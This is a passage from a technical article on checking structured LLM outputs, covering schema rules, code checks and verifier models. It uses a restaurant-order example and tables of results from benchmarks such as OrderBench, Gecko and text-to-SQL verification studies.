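| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | +2.0 (+0.7 to +3.7) |

| Model | Unsafe, prompt only | Unsafe, schema enforced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 8.3% | −5.0 (−8.0 to −2.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% | 14.3% | −0.7 (−2.0 to +0.7) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.0% | 41.7% | −3.3 (−6.0 to −1.0) |

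Enforcement had no clear effect on how many orders the three larger models got right, since their intervals include zero, but it made Llama and Gemma somewhat safer. Gemma's remaining 41.7% means that it accepted at least 117 of the benchmark's 120 orders that a restaurant should turn down or query, each in a valid object.

When every object is valid, a schema check accepts them all, so its precision equals the generator's success rate. With the schema only in the prompt, 206 of Llama's 300 objects were valid and 95 were right, so at most 46% of the objects that passed a schema check were right. With enforcement, all 300 passed and 108 (36%) were right. The restaurant gets a few more correct orders, but also many more wrong ones that its program would otherwise have rejected.

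The shares of correct orders understate how well the models would do in practice, because the matching is strict. An order that omits a default size counts as wrong, although the kitchen would probably serve the right meal. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS got only 11 of the 30 diet conflicts right, but it accepted none of them unsafely. It chose the wrong status in only four of all 300 orders. In at least 15 of its 19 failures on diet conflicts, it therefore correctly declined to accept the order but left something in the list of items or recorded the customer's constraints inexactly.

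The orders are also artificial. Li produced them from handwritten templates, which makes the reference answers easy to inspect but reveals little about how real customers talk. Forty per cent are orders the restaurant shouldn't accept, surely a far higher share than a real restaurant gets. Li tried only one prompt, and a better one might have helped the weaker models considerably. OrderBench is best read as a collection of mistakes that valid objects can contain. It doesn't measure how often a particular restaurant would see them, and the models Li tested are now well behind the best.

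### How far code rules reach

Code rules can catch many of these mistakes. For the restaurant's schema from the first section, a rule that checks the menu and the allergens might look like this:

```python
def check(order, menu):
    for line in order["items"]:
        dish = menu.get(line["item"])
        if dish is None:
            return "dish not on the menu"
        allergens = set(dish["allergens"])
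        for extra in line["add"]:
            if extra not in dish["additions"]:
                return "addition not available"
            allergens |= set(dish["additions"][extra])
        if allergens & set(order["allergies"]):
            return "conflict with an allergy"
    return "accept"
```

The function looks for each dish on the menu, then for each addition among those that go with the dish. It collects the allergens of both and rejects the order if any of them is in the customer's list of allergies.

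The table below sorts the failures in the 1,200 OrderBench outputs with the schema enforced by the simplest check that could stop them. The first four rows account for all 193 unsafe acceptances. The numbers in the other rows are calculated from Li's rounded percentages, and one output can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Outputs | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acceptance in an order for a missing dish | 62 | Menu lookup |
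| Unsafe acceptance in an order with an unavailable addition | 49 | Menu lookup |
| Unsafe acceptance in an order from a customer with an allergy | 51 | Allergen table |
| Unsafe acceptance in an order that conflicts with a diet | 31 | Dietary labels on the menu |
| Change applied to the wrong items | about 97 | Comparison with the customer's words |
| "Without" misunderstood | about 80 | Comparison with the customer's words |
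| Wrong quantity or size | about 65 | Comparison with the customer's words |
| Allergy recorded wrongly | about 56 | Comparison with the customer's words |

Menu lookups could stop up to 111 of the 193 unsafe acceptances, or 58%. They work when the object still names an item the restaurant doesn't have. For example, Qwen3 accepted a classic burger with pineapple, and a lookup would find no pineapple among the additions. But if a model silently replaced a missing dish with a similar one from the menu, the lookup would find nothing wrong.

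The allergen table could stop up to 51 more and the dietary labels up to 31, so code could in principle catch every unsafe acceptance. But these two checks fail if the generator left out the allergy or diet, as with the allergy in the first section. One customer in OrderBench said, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries," and Qwen3 accepted the order. Code can catch this only if the object lists dairy as a constraint. The rule above can also fail because of a difference in wording, since "nuts" in the order doesn't match "peanut" in the table. A fixed list of allergens in the schema would prevent such mismatches, but the generator could still leave out an allergy.

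The last row of the table shows that this is a practical problem. About 56 outputs failed to carry the customer's allergies over correctly, and only 240 of the 1,200 outputs came from the two categories about allergies. The allergen table might stop all of the 51 unsafe acceptances or none, depending on how many of them are among these 56 outputs.

Code has fewer errors to find when the generator is stronger. GPT-OSS made no mistakes in the two categories about missing dishes and additions, so a menu lookup would have caught none of its errors. Of its 56 failures with the schema enforced, 25 were in the categories about leaving things out and about which items a change applies to. The kitchen could have made most of these orders, and only the customer would have noticed the error. Another 19 were diet conflicts. Code could catch some of these with a rule that an order without the status "accepted"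 must have no items, which JSON Schema can express with `if` and `then`.

Rules that compare parts of the output with each other have caught few errors so far. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) collected 3,997 outputs from nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and validated them with Pydantic. Some rules went beyond JSON Schema, such as requiring the stated number of entities to equal the number listed and the main entity to be in the list. Of 1,126 failures, none had such a mismatch as its main cause. Each failure received only one label, and formatting problems took priority, so the classification may hide a few cases. Still, a model that misreads its source can easily write an output that is internally consistent. For example, it may miss one of five entities, list the other four and correctly count four.

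Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, directly measured how much extra rules improve the content. They tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on several office tasks. In one task the model extracted fields from made-up invoices and complaints, and an automatic scorer marked 642 of its 1,194 valid outputs as less than fully correct. Shapiro and colleagues treat these as suspected errors until a person has checked them. For three other tasks they ran the model with and without extra code rules, on 15 examples each. With the rules, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 stayed at 0.867 for database queries, rose from 0.966 to 0.973 for questions about company policy, and rose from 0.920 to 0.933 for sorting support requests. With so few examples, differences this small could be chance.

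The value of a code rule depends on the information it adds. A menu lookup checks the output against facts that the generator may have got wrong, whereas a rule about matching totals only compares the generator's statements with one another. Most of the errors that remain after a menu lookup involve what the customer said.

Code can sometimes check whether the arguments match the request. Gurram scored the agents without a model, by extracting the city, date or patient from each request and comparing it with the arguments the agent used. This was possible because the requests came from 38 known templates, and Gurram wrote a separate parser for each. Gurram still had to leave out 25 tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow", and 15 calendar tasks that didn't give enough detail. Restaurant customers don't follow templates, so comparing an order with what they said usually takes a verifier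 model.

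## How does a verifier model judge an output?

A verifier is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. The developer decides what to show it, what to ask, and what form the answer should take. These choices affect which errors the verifier can find and how often it rejects a good output.

### A verifier for the two bowls

The customer with the peanut allergy wants two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. The generator has listed the allergy correctly but put both bowls on one line, with avocado. A prompt for the verifier might look like this:

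```
You check restaurant orders before the kitchen gets them.
Compare the order with the customer's words. Use the menu only
to understand what the dishes are.

Answer "pass", "fail" or "unclear" on each point:
- dishes: the order has every dish the customer wants and no others
- quantities: the number of each dish is right
- changes: additions and removals are on the right dishes only
- allergies: the order lists every allergy the customer mentioned

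If a point is not a "pass", the verifier quotes the customer's relevant words, names the field and explains the problem in one sentence. It answers "unclear" if the customer's words allow several readings. It does not correct the order itself.

Customer's words: {request}
Menu: {menu}
Order: {order}
```

The verifier should answer:

```json
{
  "problems": [
    {
      "point": "changes",
      "quote": "only one with avocado",
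      "field": "items[0].add",
      "explanation": "Both bowls have avocado, but the customer wants it on one."
    }
  ],
  "results": {
    "dishes": "pass",
    "quantities": "pass",
    "changes": "fail",
    "allergies": "pass"
  }
}
```

A program reads the verifier's answer, so the answer needs its own schema. The schema can require all four results and limit each to the three permitted words. It puts the problems before the results so that the model reasons before it judges. It has no field for an overall verdict, because code can work that out by accepting the order only if all four results are "pass". Code can also confirm that the quotation occurs in what the customer said.

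Like the order, the verifier's answer can be valid and still be wrong. If the program can't read the answer or never receives one, it has to treat the order as not accepted.

### Two designs in use

Instructor, a Python library for structured output, lets developers attach a verifier to a single field of a Pydantic class. As Instructor's *Understanding Semantic Validation with Structured Outputs* explains, the developer writes criteria in plain language and passes them to a function called `llm_validator`, which has a model judge the field's value. In one example, a product description must be factual, free of hyperbole and between 50 and 200 words long. Ordinary code would be better for checking the length, since it can count words exactly and at no cost. The guide recommends using types first, then explicit rules, and a model only for complex criteria, because each check by a model adds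 another call.

The model's answer has three fields: `is_valid`, an optional `reason` and an optional `fixed_value`. The verdict comes before the explanation, unlike in the restaurant's version. Because the reason is optional, an answer can be valid even if it rejects a value without saying what is wrong. A program that uses the fixed value acts on unchecked content. For fields that affect safety, Li recommends asking the customer for clarification instead of repairing the order automatically.

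A check on one field wouldn't find the avocado mistake, because `["avocado"]` is a valid list of additions. Finding it requires comparing the list with the quantity and the customer's words. Instructor also supports checks on a whole object, such as whether a report's summary matches its key findings, but the developer has to pass in everything the model needs for the comparison.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, describe an agent system called HEART. A planner divides the user's request into steps, other model calls carry them out, and a verifier judges each result on four criteria:

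- **Task completion:** the result achieves the objective of the step.
- **Argument consistency:** the arguments fit the user's intent and the tool's schema.
- **Execution validity:** the tool ran without errors and returned output of the expected form.
- **Constraint satisfaction:** the outcome respects access permissions, business rules and similar limits.

The verifier answers PASS or FAIL in JSON. If any criterion fails, it must answer FAIL, name the failed criteria and diagnose the problem.

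This verifier can miss the planner's mistakes because its prompt includes the tool's result, the step from the plan and the tool's schema, but not the user's original request. If the planner had misread the customer's request as "order two vegan bowls with avocado", the faulty order would match the plan and probably pass. The check also comes after the tool has run, when the kitchen might already have the order.

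HEART's pass rate on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use real online services, falls from 75.1% to 47.6% without the verifier. Jin and colleagues report the same rate for HEART with retries switched off, so the drop measures the combined effect of the verifier and the retries.

### What else to show it

A verifier can also look at what happens when the output runs. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which an agent tries out its tool calls before making them for real. A judge model then reads the conversation, the calls, the simulated results and the tools' schemas. The judge accepted 96.7% of successful attempts when the results came from real tools and 91.3% when they were simulated. It accepted 12.5% of failed attempts in both cases.

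Showing a verifier earlier rounds of checking and repair makes it more lenient, according to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026).

### One question or a checklist

A verifier can be asked one broad question, such as whether the order is right, or several narrower ones. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested whether narrower questions work better. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score successful and failed attempts at the same command-line task on three criteria: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of errors. With any one criterion, the successful attempt got the higher score 75.2 to 76.4% of the time. Averaging all three scores raised this modestly, to 78.3%.

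HEART and the restaurant's prompt require every point to pass instead of averaging the results, so one correct "fail" is enough to stop a wrong order. But wrong rejections also add up. If each of four points wrongly fails 3% of right orders, and these mistakes are independent, only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of right orders get through. A long checklist can therefore reject many right orders even if every item on it is fairly reliable.

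The restaurant's four points are the same for every customer. In Gecko, the judge model first writes a checklist for each task, preferably with four to eight items, based on the user's request and any policy that applies. For tasks that change something, one item must confirm that nothing outside the request changed. A checklist for the two bowls could include "exactly one bowl has avocado", which is easier to judge than a general point about changes. But if the model misreads the request while writing the list, it will check the wrong thing.

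### Scores and thresholds

A verifier can return a probability instead of a verdict, and the program accepts the output if the probability exceeds a threshold. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a Qwen3.5-9B model judged short answers to factual questions without seeing the correct answers. The table shows its results on answers from a smaller model that was right 65% of the time. The precision is calculated from the published, rounded rates.

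| Threshold | True accept rate | False accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 90% | 33% | 84% |
| 0.881 | 75% | 6% | 96% |
| 0.974 | 53% | 2% | 98% |

Every row uses the same verifier with a different threshold. A threshold of 0.974 rejects nearly half of the right answers, although it sounds as if it would exclude only doubtful ones. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on examples.

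If the verifier gives a mark from 1 to 5, the program can calculate a finer score by averaging the five marks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one order has a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, while another has 90% and 10%. The most likely mark is 5 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9. In one example from Kwok and colleagues, the verifier made 100 comparisons between a correct and a faulty attempt to speed up a database query. With plain marks from 1 to 5, the correct attempt won 12 times and the other 88 comparisons were ties. With weighted averages on a 20-step scale, the correct attempt won 77 times and the faulty one 23 times.

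The averages are mainly useful for choosing among several outputs, and they require token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. They also don't show which field is wrong or why. The generator needs that information to correct a mistake, and the verifier's answer about the avocado includes it.

### "If unsure, accept"

Many verifiers return only a verdict, so the developer has no score threshold to adjust. An instruction in the prompt can partly make up for this by setting how the verifier decides uncertain cases. For example, Gecko's prompt for checking the arguments of a tool call includes the instruction "If uncertain about validity, default to considering the argument valid."

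To see why this acts as a threshold, take 1,000 made-up orders, of which 800 are right:

| The verifier is | Right orders | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sure the order is right | 700 | 30 |
| Unsure | 80 | 70 |
| Sure the order is wrong | 20 | 100 |

With "if unsure, accept", the restaurant accepts 780 right orders and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. With "if unsure, reject", it accepts 700 right orders and 30 wrong ones, and precision rises to 96%. The instruction changes whether the orders in the middle row are accepted, but it doesn't make the verifier better at telling right orders from wrong ones.

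Which instruction is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong order does harm *a* and rejecting a right one does harm *b*, accepting does less harm on average when the probability that the order is right exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong order is nine times as bad as a needless retry, the threshold should be 0.9, and it should be higher for a missed allergy.

Gecko's argument check can be lenient because a judge looks at the whole attempt later. With each of three different models, the check accepted every correct argument but missed 29 to 37% of the semantic errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report results without the one-sentence instruction, so it is unclear how much of this leniency comes from it.

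Wording controls a verifier's strictness less dependably than a number does. When Yue and Vance told their verifier to accept an answer only if it was fully correct and the verifier was certain of it, the share of answers it accepted fell only from 70% to 68%, probably because the model was already confident about most of the answers it accepted. Changing the standard for acceptance can have a much larger effect. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared a strict and a lenient wording of a safety rule, 32 to 70.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and almost all of them changed from unsafe to safe.

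A developer can also shift the threshold by accident. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged answers to 600 difficult questions, with the correct answer in view. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the mistakes were wrong answers that the models accepted. With a long prompt containing rules and examples, this share fell to 52.4%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Switching models had an even larger effect. On 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the setups agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. The average accuracy of 96.5% is probably too high, since most of the labels came from the models' own majority vote, but this is less likely to explain the shift in the kind of mistake. A restaurant that changes its verifier's model or prompt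 should measure both accept rates again.

A verifier can leave some cases undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes one that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person. The method sets the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among its verdicts stays below a limit the user chooses.

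### Prompting or training

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Kwok and colleagues compared such a model with a general one on pairs of robot videos, where the verifier had to pick the robot that had made more progress. RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 recordings, was right 81.4% of the time. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and no such training was right 70.8% of the time with plain marks, but 87.4% with averaged probabilities and eight repeated judgements. The Qwen model was more than four times as large, so the comparison doesn't settle whether training is worthwhile, but it suggests trying a better way of reading the score first. Averaging also helped RoboReward-8B, reducing its error in predicting human marks from 1.11 to 0.72.

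### A verifier that gathers evidence

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs its own checks on an agent's finished work. Six model roles propose, perform and review the checks, but ordinary code computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass. The roles exchange only objects that fit a schema.

1. An extractor turns the agent's work into a set of claims, ending with the claim that the task is done. This happens before any check, so the results can't influence what gets checked.
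2. A compiler turns the task into *obligations*, which are conditions that finished work has to meet. For the final claim, it sees the task and some information about the starting state, but nothing the agent did. The agent therefore can't lower the standard, for instance by treating the supplied tests as the whole task.
3. A critic looks for gaps. It tries to describe a result that meets every obligation but fails the task, or one that completes the task but breaks an obligation.
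4. For each obligation, one role proposes a way to check it, another carries out the check, and a third reviews whether the evidence is sufficient.
5. The code combines the evidence into a verdict.

Suppose the compiler's obligations for the restaurant were "the order has two vegan bowls" and "the order includes avocado". The critic could output a counterexample, such as an order with avocado on both bowls, which meets both obligations. The list would then need "exactly one bowl has avocado".

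Each obligation also specifies what counts as evidence. For some, the record of the agent's commands is enough, while others require inspecting the delivered files. The final verdict is "verified" if every obligation holds on conclusive evidence and at least some of that evidence comes from the delivered files. If all obligations hold but some of the evidence is weaker, the verdict is "supported". If some checks are impossible and the rest hold, it is "partial". A "refuted" verdict requires conclusive evidence against a mandatory obligation, and everything else is "unverified". A crashed check or a malformed answer never counts in the work's favour.

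Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered only for the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system succeeded on 30 of these, compared with 24 for the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues using the same model. This lead is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring method had reached about 28 with a different model and access to token probabilities. A task also counted as a success if a passing attempt tied with a failing one for the top rank.

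The system helped more when it gave an agent feedback during the work. The same agent solved more tasks with it on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult maths) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Each figure comes from a single run per task. The verifier also made the work take about ten times as long, and there was no comparison with an agent that used the extra time another way.

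A verifier that runs checks can find errors that a benchmark's tests miss. In one case, a task required a fast program for computing a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and one attempt passed the benchmark's tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix with very large and very small entries for which the program did not meet the condition stated in the task. The benchmark missed this because it tested correctness on only one matrix of each size.

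Of the six failures in the selection test, two happened because the verifier checked an attempt against material the agent itself had produced, two because it read a clause of the task too literally, and two because it couldn't run the decisive check.

Sun and colleagues then reran some of the cases where GPT-5.6 Luna had made mistakes, using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in all six roles. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. Luna marked a wrong answer as verified because it relied on the agent's faulty ranking. Terra limited its verdict to what the record showed and returned "partial". In another attempt at the same task, Luna marked a correct answer as refuted because no output in the record showed the required software version. Terra's review step flagged that missing evidence doesn't disprove an answer, and a revised check marked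 the answer as verified.

Both models still accepted a faulty database recovery after comparing it with the database the agent had repaired. Checking a dish against the order's own allergy list has the same weakness. Both models also rejected a correct video program because it imported `sys`, a standard part of Python, when the task mentioned only three other libraries.

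## Do verifiers catch errors that schemas cannot?

Verifiers catch errors that pass schema checks. In the studies that measured this, they caught anywhere from a small minority of such errors to nearly nine in ten, depending on the kind of error and on how many correct outputs the verifier also rejected. By 2024, OpenAI researchers had shown that models can help catch bugs in model-written code. Gecko, the simulator in which an agent tries out its tool calls, provides the most direct comparison because it applies both rules and a model to the same calls.

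### Rules and a model on the same calls

Gecko first checks each call against rules taken from the tools' schemas. The tool must exist, the call must have all the required arguments and no unknown ones, and the values must have the right types, ranges and formats. A helper model then checks requirements that the schema states only in words. For example, a tool called `get_stock_price` accepts any string, but its description asks for a stock ticker. "Apple Inc." passes the rules, but the helper should flag it because the ticker is AAPL.

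To test both layers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write function calls for tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. The benchmark's scoring identified the correct calls, and people sorted the incorrect ones into errors of form and semantic errors.

| Helper model | Right calls accepted | Errors of form caught | Semantic errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
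| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The perfect score on errors of form was expected, because an error counted as one of form if the call broke the schema, which is what the rules test. The last column is more informative because it covers errors that a schema check alone would have missed. Even a small model caught nearly two thirds of them.

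Catching that many errors without rejecting a single correct call is unusually good. The instruction to accept when uncertain probably helps. The prompt also allows values beyond the examples in a description, so "internship" passes if the description mentions "full-time, part-time".

The helper's job is also fairly narrow. Its prompt focuses on whether each argument fits its description, and much less on whether it is what the user wanted. It might catch "a couple of bowls" in the restaurant's allergy list, but it would probably miss avocado on both bowls if the user didn't want that.

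### Judging the whole task

Gecko uses a separate judge model to compare the agent's whole attempt with the user's request. In one task, the agent had to create a folder called `temp` inside another called `document` and move a report into it. It created `temp` next to `document` instead. Every call was valid, but the judge rejected the attempt because `temp` was in the wrong place.

The judge from the previous section accepted 96.7% of successful attempts and 12.5% of failed ones when it saw results from real tools. GPT-4o solves 61.0% of these tasks without help. At that success rate, about 8% of the attempts the judge accepted would be failures, compared with 39% of all attempts. With simulated results, the share of failures among accepted attempts would hardly change, but the judge would reject more of the successful attempts.

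Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of Gecko one at a time to see how much each contributed. They used GPT-4o as the generator and allowed up to three retries on each of 200 tasks with several rounds of conversation.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without Gecko | 61.0% |
| Full Gecko | 72.0% |
| No argument checks (rules and helper model) | 70.5% |
| No running record of the task's state | 68.0% |
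| No judge of the whole task | 61.5% |

Without the judge, nearly all of the gain disappears. The argument checks account for 1.5 points, or three tasks, which could be chance. The errors that Gecko corrected fit this result. Among 28 conversations that failed without Gecko and succeeded with it, 16 had involved an incomplete plan, which can consist entirely of valid calls. Wrong arguments were involved in 12 and the wrong tool in 9, with some overlap among the three types of error.

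Schema checks may be more useful than the experiment suggests. It removed the rules and the helper model together, so it did not measure the effect of either alone. The judge was still there and may have caught some of the same errors later. GPT-4o also seldom writes malformed calls. In 19 single-turn tasks that Gecko corrected, only two of the original attempts lacked a parameter. The rules would catch more errors from a weaker generator.

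The 10.5-point drop from removing the judge also reflects the loss of explanations and retries, as well as the loss of error detection. Without the judge, the system treated any attempt with at least one tool call as a success, so it rarely retried. Extra attempts help even without a verifier. A majority vote over five attempts solved 66.0% of the tasks, but it used more tokens than Gecko.

Splitting the work between rules and several model calls seemed to matter. When Zhang and colleagues put all of Gecko's jobs into one prompt, GPT-4o solved 58.0% of the tasks, fewer than with no help. The choice of model mattered less. Using GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-4o as the judge lowered the score by one point, and using a stronger model for the argument check did not raise it.

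### Queries that answer the wrong question

Database queries are a harder test for a verifier because a wrong query usually runs and returns a plausible result. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. A strong generator had written the queries to answer questions from three benchmarks, and 73% of them were right according to the benchmarks' scoring.

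Suppose a restaurant manager asks, "How many customers ordered a vegan bowl in May?" and the generator writes a query that counts orders instead of customers. Alrashed and colleagues tested two ways to catch this kind of error.

The first translates the query back into ordinary language. One model call reads the query and writes the question it would answer: "How many orders for a vegan bowl were there in May?" This call doesn't see the manager's question, because it might otherwise read the intended meaning into a faulty query. Another call compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5. A score below 4 means rejection.

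The second method runs the query on invented data. A model makes up a small database and the right answer to the manager's question. For example, the database might contain one customer who ordered two bowls on different days, so the right answer is 1. The software runs the query, gets 2, and rejects the query. This method needs no real customer data, and the model can include awkward cases such as duplicates and empty values.

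The table compares both methods with simply asking the model whether the query is right.

| Check | Wrong queries caught | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Translating back | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Running on invented data | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Both new methods must accept | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three must accept | 63.6% | 32.6% |

The system can flag 64% of errors, the study's headline figure (last row), but only by also rejecting about a third of the correct queries. The best single method caught about 40% of errors.

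Combining the methods helps because they make different mistakes. If the two new methods' mistakes were independent, 39% of the wrong queries would get past both, and 40% did. This is encouraging because both methods used the same model. Their mistakes probably differ because one method compares two sentences and the other compares two results.

With all three checks, the system answered 59.2% of the questions and declined to answer the rest, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 73.0% to 83.1%. From these figures, the checks are worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. They are also slow. The direct question took 8 seconds, translating back took 41 and running on invented data took 51.

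Alrashed and colleagues read 40 of the verdicts to see what had gone wrong. Many of the wrong queries that passed left out a column the user had asked for or loosened a filter, for example by turning an "and" into an "or". The right queries that failed often used an unexpected method, such as computing a maximum instead of sorting the rows and taking the first.

Older models caught far more errors in *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark of 999 wrong queries and 1,019 right ones. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 67 to 87% of the wrong queries when asked directly. But they also rejected 14 to 39% of the right ones, so part of the difference is due to their strictness. Most of the generators were also weaker, so their errors were probably easier to see, whereas Alrashed and colleagues used a strong generator to get subtle mistakes. As generators improve, their remaining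 errors may well become harder for verifiers to find.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The rates for database queries depend on labels that are often wrong. The benchmarks contain a reference query for each question, and a generated query counts as right if it returns the same result as the reference on the benchmark's database. If the reference is faulty, a correct generated query counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it is scored as having missed an error.

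For a question about the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, the reference query looked up NY instead of NC. For another, about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, the reference query counted table rows, which happened to give the right number because no city appeared twice. For Loudoun County, the same query would count 36 rows for 16 cities.

The verifier that runs queries on invented data rejected 1,067 reference queries. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of them by hand and found 63 faulty, mostly because the query was wrong and sometimes because the question was ambiguous. The reference was faulty in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had accepted the generated query, and in 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both queries.

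The abstract presents this as a finding that over two-thirds of "generator failures" come from flawed labels. That goes further than the evidence, because the sample consisted of reference queries the verifier had rejected, not the generator's recorded failures. The 90 sampled cases also over-represent the smaller groups. Correcting for group size gives an estimate of 674 faulty references out of 1,067 (63%), with a 99% interval from 359 to 910. The people who built the verifier also decided which references were faulty.

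Still, independent audits also found many faults. Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, found error rates of 52.8% in BIRD, one of the three benchmarks, and 66.1% in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer one. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports at least one fault in 61.1% of about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data.

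Alrashed and colleagues estimate that, with corrected labels, running queries on invented data catches about 59% of wrong queries instead of 40.5%, and rejects about 4% of right ones instead of 16.9%. They give no corrected figures for the combinations, which probably also do better than the table suggests.

The scoring also accepts some wrong answers. *SpotIt* (2025) gives an example from a hospital database in which two mismatched queries both return 2, so comparing the results reveals no difference. A restaurant that tests its verifier on a few past orders could make the same mistake if it compares only the totals and the wrong order happens to cost as much as the right one.

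The audit by Thinking Machines also shows that a model can miss most errors. OpenAI's o3 reviewed the pairs of questions and queries alongside human experts. When it flagged an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, so a developer who checked only its objections would overrate it. It caught only 24.5% of the errors that the experts flagged.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors cause an error message and others produce a normal-looking result, which makes a large difference to whether a model notices them. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, put errors into the records of agents at work, had models continue from there, and scored whether they flagged the previous step as wrong. The table gives the range of scores for eleven general-purpose models.

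| Error in the previous step | How often the models flagged it |
|---|---|
| Tool that doesn't exist | 61–98% |
| Missing or superfluous argument | 24–98% |
| Wrong value for an argument | 29–97% |
| Existing tool that doesn't suit the task | 4–37% |

The first three often lead to an error message, which the model can read before it answers, but an unsuitable tool with valid arguments returns a result. The high rates for wrong values therefore don't mean that these models would notice a wrong value in a call that ran normally.

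Unfortunately, the hardest error can also be the most common. In a sample of GPT-4o's work on BFCL, 70 of the 76 errors that Huang and colleagues sorted were wrong choices of tool, and none involved a tool that didn't exist. (On other benchmarks, the mix was more even.)

The low detection rates need some qualification. GPT-4o flagged only 23% of the unsuitable tools but scored 59% when it had to supply the corrected call, so models sometimes recover without flagging the error. This doesn't help a program that waits for a verdict. A separate verifier might be more critical, since the models were judging what looked like their own work. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o made up many of the errors in the test.

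Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, studied newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,000 requests in Chinese. They measured which errors the models make as generators:

| Error | Share of requests, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Needed call not made | 14–34% of requests that needed one |
| Wrong arguments | 17–21% of the same requests |
| Call made when it shouldn't be | 19–33% of requests designed to tempt the model |

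The requests are deliberately difficult. On an easier mix, GPT-5.4 made 4% of the calls it shouldn't have made, compared with 33% on the original mix.

When the generator omits a call, a schema check has nothing to test. Code can require a call only if it can determine that the request needs one. An unnecessary call can also be valid under the schema. For all five models, the most common wrong arguments were about time, affecting 8 to 10% of the requests that needed a call. For example, a range of several days passes the schema check even if the user named a single date.

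Model judges are also least reliable when they check a call's arguments. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors and gave it the correct call for comparison. Of the verdicts they checked, human reviewers agreed with all those on missing and unnecessary calls, but with only 88 to 93% of those on wrong arguments. A verifier in a live system would presumably do worse because it has no correct call to compare against.

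In the same study, Xu and colleagues built their benchmark by testing candidate calls with a schema check, models that judged the content, and a real run. Without the content check, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, although the calls were valid and ran. An increase is believable, but its size isn't a guide to ordinary use. Almost no other model check achieves a rate of 0%, which perhaps reflects how the researchers chose or labelled the cases.

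Verifiers also seem to have more trouble with details than with the main point of an output. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tests this on word problems that a model has to turn into equations for an optimisation program. The better of two verifiers caught 95% of errors in the choice of variables and 94% in the objective, but only 79% in the constraints and 72% in the numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar difference for mathematical statements translated into the proof language Lean. Models reliably found explicit mismatches but struggled to tell whether a translation preserved the meaning. They also raised many false alarms.

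Rejecting an output is easier than explaining what is wrong with it. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, when the user had stated a filter condition explicitly, the six models identified that it was missing in 36 to 71% of the queries that lacked it, compared with 0 to 14% when the condition was only implied. None of the models ever identified the wrong type of join, which is a mistake in how a query combines two tables.

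### Verifiers on errors of form

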